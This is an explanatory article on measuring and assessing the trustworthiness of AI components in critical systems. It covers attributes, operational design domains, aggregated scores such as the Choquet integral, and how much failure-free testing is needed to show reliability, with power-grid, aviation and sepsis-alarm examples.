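# How the trustworthiness of AI-based critical systems is measured and assessed

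## What makes an AI-based critical system trustworthy?

A critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, cause heavy damage or interrupt an essential service. Examples include railway signalling, the flight controls of an airliner, the control room of a power grid and the patient monitors in an intensive care ward. Critical infrastructure is the broader term for the networks and facilities that deliver essential services, such as electricity, water, transport and health care. An AI component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by an engineer. The people who build, run and regulate a critical system with such a component need a way to find out whether they can rely on it.

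Sheh and Stanley (2026) expect infrastructure operators to increasingly use AI for tasks ranging from monitoring plants to responding to cyberattacks. Their planning note from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*, lists what these settings require of AI, including deterministic behaviour, a gradual rather than sudden loss of performance, and a safe state to fall back on.

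### Three examples

The first example, from aviation, is the airborne collision avoidance system, which tracks nearby aircraft and, if one is on a collision course, gives the pilot an advisory such as a climb or a turn. The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, chooses its advisories from a table of scores too large for current aircraft computers. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes training a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called weights, to approximate the table in far less memory.

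The second example is a power grid. Each line can carry only so much current before it overheats and automatic protection disconnects it. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) defines congestion as the grid exceeding such limits, either with everything in service or after the loss of an element (the "N-1" case, for one loss). A dispatcher can often relieve a line by opening or closing circuit breakers elsewhere, because this changes the paths open to the current. *Power Grid Topology Control* (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026) points out that such switching uses equipment already in place, while changing the output of power stations is often expensive. Choosing which breakers to switch is hard, and engineers mostly do it by experience and manual simulation.

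An AI assistant would shorten the search. In the prototype of *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023), a trained agent proposes switching actions in under three seconds, and the dispatcher picks one and confirms it. Another tool, GridOptions, has been used in a real control room. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, call it the first AI-based decision-support tool to reach a transmission operator's control room. It is unclear whether GridOptions contains an AI component in the sense used here because, according to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), it screened its options with fast load-flow calculations, which compute the flow on each line from physical equations. The grid assistant in the examples below is therefore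 closer to the prototype.

The third example is a hospital alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A model reads vital signs and laboratory results from patients' records and alerts staff when the pattern resembles earlier cases of sepsis.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trustworthiness is a property of the system, while trust is a user's willingness to depend on it when something is at stake. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do, overtrust when it exceeds that, and undertrust when it falls short. A dispatcher who has seen forty good suggestions in a row may stop checking them, although the assistant is no better than it was on the first day. Nurses who used a bad first version of the sepsis alarm may keep ignoring a much improved second one. Reliance is what the person does with an output, such as accepting, checking or overriding it. It need not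 follow trust, since a nurse with six other patients may act on an alarm she doubts.

*Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier et al., 2023) takes its definition of trustworthiness from a draft international standard: the ability to "meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". A grid assistant that never makes a harmful suggestion still fails this definition if nobody can produce evidence of that. Stakeholders also expect different things. The dispatcher wants usable suggestions quickly, the safety engineer wants a limit on the harm a bad suggestion can do, and the certification auditor wants to see how the developers arrived at the component. Mattioli and colleagues therefore look for trustworthiness in the development process, the tools and the people responsible as well as in the product.

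### The attributes, and how they come apart

Engineers divide trustworthiness into attributes that they can examine one at a time. Five of them matter most for critical systems.

| Attribute | Meaning | Question for the grid assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Probability of working without failure for a stated time or number of uses, under stated conditions | How many requests in a row will it answer with a workable action? |
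| Safety | Under defined conditions, no danger to life, health, property or the environment | Can a suggestion lead to a blackout? |
| Security | Protection against unauthorised access, misuse and attack | Can an outsider change its inputs or its weights? |
| Robustness | Ability to keep performing when something disturbs the inputs, by accident or on purpose | Do its suggestions stay sound when a sensor drifts? |
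| Resilience | Ability to recover after performance has fallen | How soon is it useful again after a data feed fails? |

Sources distinguish these properties in slightly different ways. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the institute's risk management framework, counts withstanding an adverse event as resilience in one place and defines resilience as the return to normal function afterwards in another. The second, narrower definition keeps resilience distinct from robustness.

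A system can have one attribute and lack another. Suppose the grid assistant has answered every request for a year with an action that worked, so it looks reliable. If anyone inside the company network can write to the channel that carries its breaker-position readings, an intruder can falsify two readings and make the assistant propose an action that overloads a healthy line. The year of good service is no evidence against this, because nobody attacked during that year and reliability refers only to stated conditions.

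An accurate system can still be unsafe. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 suggestions relieve the congestion, but the remaining one is to disconnect a line while its parallel line is out for maintenance. If the dispatcher follows it, the current shifts to a third line, protection disconnects that one too, and a city loses power. The system's accuracy is 99.9%, but that figure gives a harmless miss and a blackout the same weight. NIST warns that measurement should account for some failures doing far more harm than others. Conversely, an assistant that returns no suggestion half the time may be safe, because the dispatcher goes back to working by hand, but too unreliable to be worth installing.

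Strength in one attribute therefore does not make up for weakness in another, which is one reason to be wary of a single overall score.

### Why conventional assurance does not carry over

Aviation has certified critical software for decades. Under standards such as DO-178C, which governs airborne software, developers start from written requirements, break them into smaller ones, and link each to the lines of code that implement it and the tests that check it. An auditor can follow these links in both directions to find requirements that were never implemented and code that no requirement justifies.

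A neural network's behaviour is in its weights, so it can't be linked to lines of code in this way. The code that runs the network is much the same whether it steers aircraft apart or recognises cats. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe how this causes problems along the whole chain. The intended behaviour emerges from the training data instead of from "shall" statements. Humans cannot interpret the individual weights, so there is nothing for a trace link to point to. Structural coverage, the usual check on the tests, also fails. It measures how much of a program's code the tests have run, and a low figure exposes untested parts. In a neural network every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test case can give 100% coverage.

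A trained network with fixed weights can give the same output every time it receives the same input, so randomness is not the problem. Bezzecchi and colleagues make the stronger claim that it also responds consistently to similar inputs, but developers have to test this for each network.

The three examples differ greatly in how much of the requirement is missing. The least is missing for the collision avoidance network, because the original table states the right advisory and a developer can compare the network with it entry by entry. The grid agent learns in a simulator from rewards, so its requirement lies partly in the reward formula and partly in how faithfully the simulator copies the real grid. Anything left out of either will also be missing from what the agent learns. The most is missing for the sepsis alarm, because what it treats as sepsis depends on which past patients somebody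 labelled as having it, and when. If one hospital recorded the diagnosis at the first suspicion and another only after a laboratory result, the training data contain two different, unwritten requirements.

Patients, treatments and power grids keep changing after a system goes into operation. However, *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) notes that most conventional processes assume developers can specify the requirements completely and precisely beforehand.

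### The operational design domain and the operational profile

If part of the requirement is in the data, somebody has to specify what the data must cover. The document for this is the operational design domain (ODD), the written list of conditions under which an AI component has to work. For the grid assistant it might look like this, with invented values:

| Condition | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
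|---|---|---|
| Network | The operator's own high-voltage grid, as in the current network model | Neighbouring grids; substations newer than the model |
| Outages | Everything in service, or one line or transformer out | Two or more elements out |
| Total load | 40% to 100% of the highest load in the training data | Lower or higher load |
| Wind and solar power | Up to 70% of generation | More than 70% |
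| Measurements | Under one minute old, all breaker positions known | Older or missing readings |
| Operating state | Normal operation | Restoration after a blackout |

The list deliberately omits the time available for a decision because that is a condition on the whole system rather than on the AI component alone. Every decision on the grid has a last moment at which it can still take effect, which Mussi and colleagues calculate by subtracting the action's lead time from the deadline. The dispatcher needs some minutes before that moment to check the agent's suggestion, but the agent answers in seconds however much time is left. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses "operational domain" for the system and "operational design domain" (ODD) for the component, whereas carmakers use "ODD" for the system.

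A system's operational domain and the operational design domain (ODD) of a network inside it can list different parameters. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) defines both for PYCASX, a research system for collision avoidance. The system's operational domain includes altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet. The network that gives vertical advisories needs only the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, so its ODD has to cover that difference instead.

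An ODD that gives only ranges leaves out the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input or situation occurs in real use. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish a complete data set, which spans the combinations of conditions in the ODD, from a representative one, which follows the distribution that the ODD prescribes for them. They propose taking that distribution from real-world data where it exists, and otherwise from simulation, physical assumptions, or experts and existing standards, in that order. A developer who has to use a later source has less reason to think that the prescribed distribution matches the real profile.

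A small calculation shows why the profile matters. Suppose the grid assistant makes a harmful suggestion once in 10,000 requests when everything is in service, and once in 100 when one line is out. With w as the share of requests that come during an outage, the overall probability of a harmful suggestion is

p = (1 − w) × 0.0001 + w × 0.01.

If outages account for 1% of requests, p is about 1 in 5,000. If a maintenance season raises their share to 10%, p rises to about 1 in 900. The assistant is then more than five times as likely to do harm, even though its weights are the same and every request is inside the ODD. Without an operational profile, a reliability figure doesn't really describe the system in use.

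### The component and the whole system

Mattioli and colleagues note that the trained model is only a small part of an industrial system. PYCASX, for example, obtains positions from satellite navigation and from ADS-B, the radio signal in which an aircraft broadcasts its own position. It then computes how close the aircraft will come, selects an advisory, resolves conflicts if there are several intruders, and drives a display and a loudspeaker. It uses neural networks only to determine advisories. Werner and colleagues assume that ordinary aviation standards will cover the parts without AI, so conventional assurance still applies to most of the system.

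A system can fail even when one of its components is flawless. If an intruder's ADS-B transmitter breaks down, the collision avoidance network receives no input about that aircraft and cannot help, however good it is. A system can also produce exact results with an imperfect component. The compressed networks do not reproduce the original table exactly, so researchers have proposed a "safety net" that combines them with small lookup tables to restore the correct values.

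In the grid assistant, a human takes the place of the lookup table. In the version that *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) presents, the dispatcher can try out a suggested action in a load-flow simulation before choosing it. The agent still needs testing by itself, even though only the combination of agent and dispatcher can cause a blackout, because a good result for the combination may be due entirely to the dispatcher. Such a result is weak evidence of how the combination would perform on a night shift with three alarms at once and no time for the simulation. Testing the agent by itself shows how much the dispatcher has to catch. It is also much easier, because a simulator can run through many grid states without anybody at the desk. European aviation guidance is similarly strict and, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, does not allow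 a learned element to be assessed less rigorously merely because it is part of a larger system.

Testing the component alone would miss just as much. A sepsis alarm can identify the right patient two hours after the doctor has started treatment. When the model is tested against the records, that alarm may well count as a success, even though it changes nothing on the ward.

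## Can trustworthiness be expressed as a score?

A grid operator choosing between two assistants would like a single number for the trustworthiness of each. To produce one, somebody must measure every attribute and then combine the measurements. Measuring most attributes is ordinary engineering, but combining the measurements is disputed because it requires deciding how much of one attribute is worth giving up for another.

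### From attributes to measures

Robustness is too broad to measure directly, since a system can tolerate one disturbance and not another. *AI Systems Trustworthiness Assessment* (Awadid, Amokrane-Ferka et al., 2024) therefore separates macro-attributes, which combine several others, from leaf attributes, which an assessor can check with a definite observation. For the grid assistant, robustness might divide into tolerance of a drifting sensor, of a missing reading and of a late one. An assessor needs a clear ODD to do this, for example to know how large a sensor drift to test. The paper finds that many AI prototypes lack a clearly defined ODD.

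The table gives one possible measure for each of eight attributes.

| Attribute | Measure | Unit | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data completeness | Share of data items that are present | % | Wrong values; situations that nobody recorded |
| Accuracy | Share of outputs that match the correct answer | % | How much harm each error does |
| Reliability | Failure rate under a stated operational profile | Failures per 10,000 requests | Any later change in the profile |
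| Safety | Average cost of an output, with a price for each kind of error | Cost units per output | Dangerous errors too rare to turn up in the test |
| Security | Share of simulated attacks that succeed | % | Attacks that the testers did not think of |
| Robustness | Average accuracy as a disturbance grows to the limit of the ODD | % | A collapse at one level of disturbance |
| Resilience | Time from a fall in performance to recovery | Minutes | Damage done in the meantime |
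| Explainability | Users' ratings of the explanations | Points on a rating scale | Whether the explanations are true |

Explainability has the weakest measures in the table. Mattioli and colleagues point out that there are no unified methods or scales for it, and that assessing it requires a good deal of human judgement.

Measures that look purely technical also depend on judgement. One formula in Mattioli and colleagues' paper scores how up to date a data item is as (1 − age / shelf life)^s, where experts choose both the shelf life and the exponent s. A breaker reading that is 30 seconds old and has a shelf life of 60 seconds scores 0.5 if the experts choose s = 1, but 0.25 if they choose s = 2.

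### Three lists of attributes

NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: safety, privacy, fairness, validity together with reliability, security with resilience, accountability with transparency, and explainability with interpretability. A 2019 NIST plan listed nine, with accuracy and objectivity as separate entries, so even one institute's list changed within four years.

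The international standards bodies ISO and IEC start from software quality instead. Their quality model for AI systems, ISO/IEC 25059, extends a general software model whose main characteristics include usability, reliability and security. In this model, robustness is a sub-characteristic of reliability, according to a draft ISO/IEC standard on neural networks. Data quality has its own standards.

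Confiance.ai, a state-supported French research programme on AI for critical systems, uses six macro-attributes: data and knowledge quality, dependability (an older umbrella term for reliability, safety and security), operability, robustness, explainability and human control. Fairness and privacy, which NIST puts at the top level, are not among the six, although an earlier version of the programme's tree had an ethics branch.

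The three lists share most of their concerns but group them differently, and the grouping affects any total score. Suppose an assessor gives equal weight to each main branch of a tree, and then to each item within a branch. Robustness is one of Confiance.ai's six macro-attributes, so it counts for one sixth of the total. In a tree with eight main branches, where robustness is one of five items under reliability, it counts for one fortieth. Equal weights are therefore not neutral, because the structure of the tree determines how much robustness counts.

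### Confiance.ai's four steps

Mattioli and colleagues base Confiance.ai's method on multi-criteria decision aiding, a family of techniques for comparing options that differ in several respects at once. The method begins with the tree, whose root is the overall evaluation and whose leaves are the elementary attributes. The grouping has to make sense to the stakeholders. Some attributes fit in more than one place. Explainability, for example, could belong under ethics or under interaction with users, and Mattioli and colleagues acknowledge that the programme's choice was arbitrary.

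In step two, each leaf gets a measure or another evaluation method that returns a number. These numbers can't be added directly because they have different units, such as minutes and percentages. Step three therefore converts each one to a scale from 0 (the property is completely absent) to 1 (the criterion is completely satisfied).

The conversion can follow a curve instead of a straight line. If a dispatcher typically has 15 minutes before an overloaded line disconnects, the difference between recovering in 14 minutes and in 16 matters far more than the difference between 2 and 4. Mattioli and colleagues recommend drawing the curve with the MACBETH technique. People judge in words, from "very weak" to "extreme", how much more attractive one level is than another, and MACBETH calculates a numerical scale that fits their answers.

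Step four combines the converted scores. If x₁ to xₙ are the measured values and u₁ to uₙ the conversions, the overall score is

u(x) = F(u₁(x₁), …, uₙ(xₙ)).

F is the aggregation function, and it has to meet three conditions:

- F(0, …, 0) = 0, so a system that has none of the properties scores 0.
- F(1, …, 1) = 1, so a system that satisfies every criterion completely scores 1.
- If no score of system X is higher than the corresponding score of system Y, then F gives X no higher a total than Y.

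These conditions exclude very few functions. The average meets them, as does the minimum, which scores a system by its worst attribute. Even the maximum meets them, although it would give full marks to an assistant with perfect accuracy and no security. The choice among these functions has to come from the preferences of the people who will use the score. In 2023 Mattioli and colleagues described this step as still in progress.

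### The weighted sum and the Choquet integral

The most common aggregation function is the weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. Take two assistants. System A scores 0.9 on accuracy and 0.3 on robustness, and system B scores 0.6 on both. With equal weights they tie:

A: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60
B: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.60

Many engineers would still prefer B, because A's high accuracy is of little use if it disappears whenever a sensor drifts. A weighted sum cannot capture that reason, because an extra tenth of accuracy adds the same amount to the score however robust the system is.

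The Choquet integral drops this assumption. It uses a value μ for every group of attributes, which is the score that a system would deserve if it satisfied that group completely and had nothing of the rest. The empty group has the value 0, the group of all attributes has the value 1, and adding an attribute to a group never lowers its value. With two attributes the calculation is short. The system gets full credit up to its lower score, because it reaches that level on both attributes. The surplus of the better attribute then counts only at the value which that attribute has alone:

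C = lower score × μ(both) + (higher score − lower score) × μ(better attribute alone).

If each attribute alone has the value 0.3 and both together have the value 1, the result is

A: 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.48
B: 0.6 × 1 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.60.

With more attributes, the assessor sorts the scores from lowest to highest and repeats the step, multiplying each increase from one score to the next by the value assigned to the group of attributes that reach the higher score.

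The only change is that A's surplus of 0.6 in accuracy is now multiplied by 0.3 instead of 0.5. A weighted sum with 0.3 on accuracy and 0.7 on robustness would also give A 0.48 and B 0.60, so a third system is needed to show how the Choquet integral differs from a weighted sum. System C scores 0.3 on accuracy and 0.9 on robustness. The Choquet integral gives it 0.48 as well, which places both unbalanced systems below the balanced one. No weighted sum can do this, because any weights that bring A below 0.60 also raise C above 0.60.

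The 0.3 expresses a preference for balance. Whoever set up the comparison chose it rather than obtaining it by testing A or B. Someone who thought that either attribute could largely substitute for the other might assign 0.7 to each alone, and A would then have the higher score, 0.72. In Confiance.ai's method, the stakeholders are supposed to supply such values. This is demanding, because ten attributes require 1,022 of them, one for each group except the empty and the full one. Analysts therefore often consider only interactions between pairs.

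The interaction in a Choquet integral is also easy to confuse with correlation, which describes how systems behave. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the principles of trustworthy AI are often positively or negatively correlated, so improving one can worsen another. The 0.3 reflects what people want from a system, and a developer who found no correlation between accuracy and robustness could still have good reason to insist on both.

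### A published score in practice

Confiance.ai's site has a worked-out scoring scheme, the *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol*, last updated in July 2025. It is for a challenge in which an AI component looks at photographs of welds and classifies each as good, defective or unknown. The total is a weighted mean of six scores, with no Choquet integral:

| Attribute | Weight |
|---|---|
| Performance | 0.30 |
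| Robustness to blur, lighting, rotation and shift | 0.25 |
| Detection of images unlike the training data | 0.20 |
| Quality of the stated uncertainty | 0.15 |
| Performance on new types of weld | 0.05 |
| Handling of gradual change in the images | 0.05 |

Accuracy treats all errors alike, a problem the performance score partly solves by assigning them different costs. Passing a defective weld as good costs 3,000 units, while rejecting a good one costs 30. To test robustness, the organisers rotate images by up to 30 degrees, shift them by up to 20 pixels and blur them until the weld is no longer visible, which they judge by eye.

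Before computing the total, the organisers stretch and compress each of the six scales so that a poor solution gets about 10 points out of 100 and a good one, with an error rate of around 3%, gets about 90. They also refined the weights after seeing how invented reference solutions scored. This is a sensible way to catch absurd rankings, such as one that rewards a component for always answering "good". It also means the organisers already had a view of which solutions were better and adjusted the formula to match.

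### AI4REALNET's indicators

AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control, instead uses an evaluation protocol with 62 indicators and 12 scenarios, according to *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* on CORDIS, the European Commission's research portal. The indicators cover technical performance and scalability, robustness and safety, and the balance between human and machine. The project runs the scenarios in a separate simulator for each field. During the run, programs that imitate failures and cyberattacks disturb the AI agent, and the project measures resilience by how the agent recovers. It assesses operators' trust and workload with questionnaires and other methods.

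With 62 indicators, an operator can see that an agent copes well with a lost line and badly with a delayed train. But one agent will almost never rank above another on all of them, so the indicators alone are not enough to decide which to buy.

The protocol, AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols*, provides for two validation campaigns. The project's report to the Commission for the year to September 2025 describes the framework but gives no results from the campaigns. AIODP's *AI4REALNET* lists the project as running until 31 March 2027, so it is too early to judge whether the indicators separate good agents from bad ones.

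A 2026 competition that carries the project's name has produced results, but they use the competition's own scoring, not the 62 indicators. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a competing controller that had to keep a simulated 118-node grid running for a week at a time. The controller searches for actions using optimisation and simulation. It has no learned decision rule, and so no AI component in the sense used here, but the same scoring would apply to a controller that did. Each scenario's score is 0.8 times an operating-cost score, which includes the cost of a blackout, plus 0.2 times a score for renewable energy use. Both component scores range from −100 to 100.

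The controller completed 184 of 208 scenarios in the validation phase, with a score of 72.93. In the final test, on different scenarios, it completed 189 of 208, but its score fell to 64.39. Krame Kadurha and colleagues have not yet isolated the cause. The total score alone does not show whether operation became more expensive or more renewable energy was wasted, and an operator would respond differently to each problem.

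### Is there anything to measure?

Measurement in the strict sense compares a property with a reference quantity of the same kind, as a balance compares a load with a known mass. Mattioli and colleagues concede that trustworthiness has no such reference and so cannot be measured in this sense, but they argue that each of its attributes can still have a scale.

Some attributes of trustworthiness are easier to score than others. Recovery time in minutes and failures per 10,000 requests mean the same in any laboratory, but accountability has no comparable unit. *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel et al., 2024), a report from the UK's national measurement institute, divides the principles of trustworthy AI into technical, socio-technical and social ones. It proposes metrics for technical principles such as robustness and socio-technical ones such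 as algorithmic fairness, but not for social ones such as accountability. A total score built from metrics therefore leaves out part of what many people mean by trustworthiness.

The objection is most serious for the total score. Confiance.ai's function u returns a degree of satisfaction, which depends on the stakeholders as well as the system. Two grid operators with different preferences could both be right in scoring the same assistant differently, one at 0.5 and the other at 0.7. So scores can rank systems that the same people assessed in the same way, but a 0.6 from one scheme can't be compared with a 0.6 from another.

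Human performance can sometimes serve as a substitute reference. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which concerns a computer model of UK airspace, developers set the pass marks for AI air traffic controllers partly by consulting human controllers and using the marks that instructors gave to human trainees. This gives a pass some meaning outside the scoring scheme, but an AI agent may fail in situations that no trainee would find difficult.

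### Can a good average hide a fatal weakness?

In the weld protocol, the total score can easily hide a failure on one attribute. A component that scores zero on detecting unfamiliar images and perfectly on the other five attributes gets a total of 0.80. That is higher than the total for a component that scores 0.79 on all six, even though the first component gives no warning when the camera lens is dirty and the weld is no longer visible.

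A Choquet integral reduces this effect but does not remove it. With the values used above, a system with perfect accuracy and zero robustness still scores 0.30, which is more than a system with 0.25 on both. The total would fall to zero only if each attribute alone were given zero weight.

The better remedy is to require a system to reach a minimum threshold before anyone computes a total. The separation standard in air traffic control is an obvious candidate, because managing traffic smoothly cannot compensate for a breach. Aircraft on the main routes typically have to stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* states that an AI agent should meet this standard at all times.

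A threshold should apply to the leaves of the tree, because an average can hide a failure on one of them. The weld protocol's robustness score, for example, is a weighted average in which blur has a weight of 0.3. A component that fails completely on blurred images and is perfect otherwise would score 0.7 before rescaling, and could pass a robustness threshold of 0.6. That threshold would also fail a system at 0.59 and pass one at 0.61, even if the test cannot reliably distinguish them.

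Profiles report the attributes side by side instead of averaging them. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a plan to assess an AI air traffic controller separately on safety, planning, coordination and interpretability, with expert instructors reviewing its solutions. In such a profile, good results on the other dimensions can't hide a bad safety result. But a buyer choosing between two agents will still weigh the four dimensions against each other, and may not be able to explain how. The profile gives the buyer more information for this judgment, but it can also make the judgment harder for outsiders to check.

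*Towards the Assessment of Trustworthy AI* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2025) replaces the total score with a yes-or-no decision backed by evidence. Its catalogue has five properties and 21 checks, spread over data collection, training and evaluation. The paper's example is an AI component that outlines tumours in MRI scans. The component's training data pass the diversity check if they come from at least three scanner manufacturers and include three specified types of image. An auditor can verify that far more easily than a diversity score of 0.7. But someone had to decide that three manufacturers are enough, and the scheme still has to combine the check results into one decision. Anisetti and colleagues call the scheme preliminary, and their example doesn't test whether systems that pass do better in hospitals.

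### Who should choose the weights?

Deciding whether accuracy should count for more than robustness means deciding which harms to tolerate, and people who bear different harms will decide differently. Giving the two equal weight is also such a decision. *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems* (Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir, 2024) calls the EU's seven requirements for trustworthy AI, from technical robustness to environmental well-being, "equally important". That may be right in the sense that none is optional, but weighting them equally in a score for a railway signalling system would need justification.

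The usual reply is to publish the weights. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) accepts that metrics, weights and aggregation rules depend on the context and on the designer, and asks providers to declare and justify them in a standard format so that regulators can compare the trade-offs. Publishing a weight lets others test how much the result depends on it, though it doesn't make the weight correct. With a weight of w on accuracy, system A's weighted sum is 0.3 + 0.6w, while B's is 0.6 whatever w is, so A ranks above B only if w is above 0.5. If the seller of A chose 0.55, a reader can see that a slightly lower weight would have put B first, and has reason to doubt the ranking. If A had stayed ahead for every weight between 0.2 and 0.8, the choice of weight would hardly matter.

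Published weights are therefore the most useful of the three replies when the comparison is close, and thresholds are the most useful when a single weakness could kill someone. A grid operator can combine all three by rejecting every assistant that fails a safety threshold, comparing the profiles of the rest, and using a total with published weights only to rank those that remain.

A drawback of published rules is that developers can build their systems around them. In the competition that Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered, the simulated attacker cancels an attack on a region if one of the lines it could target there is already out of service. Their controller therefore keeps one such line per region switched off. In their own runs of 764 scenarios, this cut the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised completed scenarios from 679 to 706. They disclose this and warn that a real attacker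 could choose another line, on a grid that already has fewer lines to spare.

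## How much testing would show that an AI component is reliable enough?

A safety threshold for the grid assistant might allow one harmful suggestion in 10,000 requests. A developer can test whether the assistant meets it by running many requests and counting the failures. Because a good assistant fails so rarely, the developer mostly needs to know how many requests in a row without a failure would be convincing.

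### Failure-free trials

Suppose that every request has the same probability p of a harmful suggestion, and that the outcome of one request has no bearing on the next. The assistant gets through a single request safely with probability 1 − p, and through n requests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A bad assistant can be lucky, so the developer picks α, the largest acceptable chance that an assistant with failure probability p passes the test. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = α and solving for n gives

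n = ln α / ln(1 − p).

With α = 0.05 and p = 0.0001, n is 2.996 / 0.000100005, or about 30,000 trials. At this α, 3/p approximates n closely enough for most purposes.

Engineers call the result 95% confidence (1 − α) that the failure probability is at most p. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that this means a system with a failure probability above p would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test, not that the system that passed has a 95% chance of being reliable. Calculating that second probability also requires an estimate of how likely the system was to be reliable before the test began.

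The test also rejects many good systems. An assistant ten times better than required, with one harmful suggestion in 100,000 requests, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials. A developer can plan to tolerate one failure, which raises the number of trials to about 47,400. The developer has to decide this before testing starts, because extending the test only after a failure gives a bad assistant a second chance to pass and raises the real α above 5%.

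For a system that runs continuously, testing can be counted in hours instead of requests. A limit of one failure in a billion hours then requires about 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years for one unit. A thousand units running side by side would still need 342 years. Civil aviation uses this limit for catastrophic failures. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, note that even this limit leaves a chance of about 10% of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

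### When the formula holds

The formula requires independent trials, a faithful operational profile and an unchanged system. Thirty thousand requests from consecutive minutes of one winter evening count as far fewer than 30,000 independent trials because the grid is in nearly the same state throughout. Repeating an identical request adds no evidence if the component has fixed weights and always gives the same output, but it can add evidence for language models, which can answer differently on each run. Vehicles in a fleet share their software, so one unusual event can stop many of them at once, as a power cut in San Francisco did to Waymo's robotaxis. Zhao and colleagues concede that independence may not hold on the road, but consider it an acceptable approximation in many practical cases.

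The result can be worthless if the operational profile used for testing doesn't match real use. An assistant that fails only when a line is out would pass any number of trials without outages, no matter how common outages are in real use.

Testers must also be able to tell when the component has failed. They can check most of the grid assistant's suggestions with a load-flow calculation. For the sepsis alarm, doctors may have to review thousands of records, and they will sometimes disagree.

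### The size of a test set

Often a developer wants to estimate an ordinary error rate, such as the share of patients whom the sepsis alarm classifies wrongly. The usual tool is a fixed test set, which the developer keeps apart from the training data. Hoeffding's inequality, a general result in probability theory, limits how far the error rate on n independent examples can stray from the true one. The chance of a gap of ε or more is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ, the chance of error that the developer accepts, gives

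n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

To estimate the error rate to within one percentage point (ε = 0.01) at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the developer needs 3.689 / 0.0002, or about 18,400 examples. Because ε is squared, narrowing the margin to a tenth of a percentage point requires about 1.84 million examples.

Because the bound holds for any true error rate, it requires more examples than necessary when errors are rare. By the earlier formula, 299 examples without an error are enough to show an error rate of at most 1%. Precision of one percentage point is also too coarse for the grid assistant, because a measured rate of zero would still be compatible with one harmful suggestion in 100.

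Hoeffding's bound also applies to a single component that the developer fixed before looking at the test set. A team that compares 100 finished candidates on the same set, and wants the bound to hold for all of them, needs about 41,500 examples. If the team studies the errors and then retrains, even 41,500 examples are too few to rely on, because the test set has influenced the component.

### The limits on very high reliability

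Testing times as long as 342,000 years are an old problem in software engineering. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. They calculated that testers would wait an average of more than a million years for the first failure if they tested one copy, and 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies.

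Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that seldom receive an input but run quickly in a test. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a month could meet the same requirement after 16 days of testing. They set this case aside because such systems are not real-time systems, but the grid assistant is much closer to this case than a flight controller is. A dispatcher asks for help occasionally, and the agent answers in under three seconds, so 30,000 trials take about a day, plus the time to check the answers.

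Cheap computing lets engineers simulate very long tests, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the doubt then shifts to whether the test equipment and the rule for recognising failures are trustworthy. For the grid assistant, a day of simulation is convincing only if the simulator reproduces the situations in which the real grid gets into trouble.

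In 1993 the same two researchers had asked what an observer with no prior opinion should expect after t₀ hours without a failure. Under their assumptions, the chance of surviving another t hours is t₀ / (t₀ + t). A thousand hours without a failure therefore give only an even chance of surviving a thousand more. Without other evidence, an even chance of surviving a billion more hours requires observing a billion hours without a failure first.

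Evidence other than test results adds limited confidence. If a development method has produced ten systems that all met their target, and each new project counts as an independent trial, the expected chance that the eleventh will meet it is 11/12. That leaves a one in twelve chance of missing the target, even if the eleventh project resembles the others. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining such evidence with testing would raise the level of reliability that engineers can demonstrate, but not enough for the most demanding requirements.

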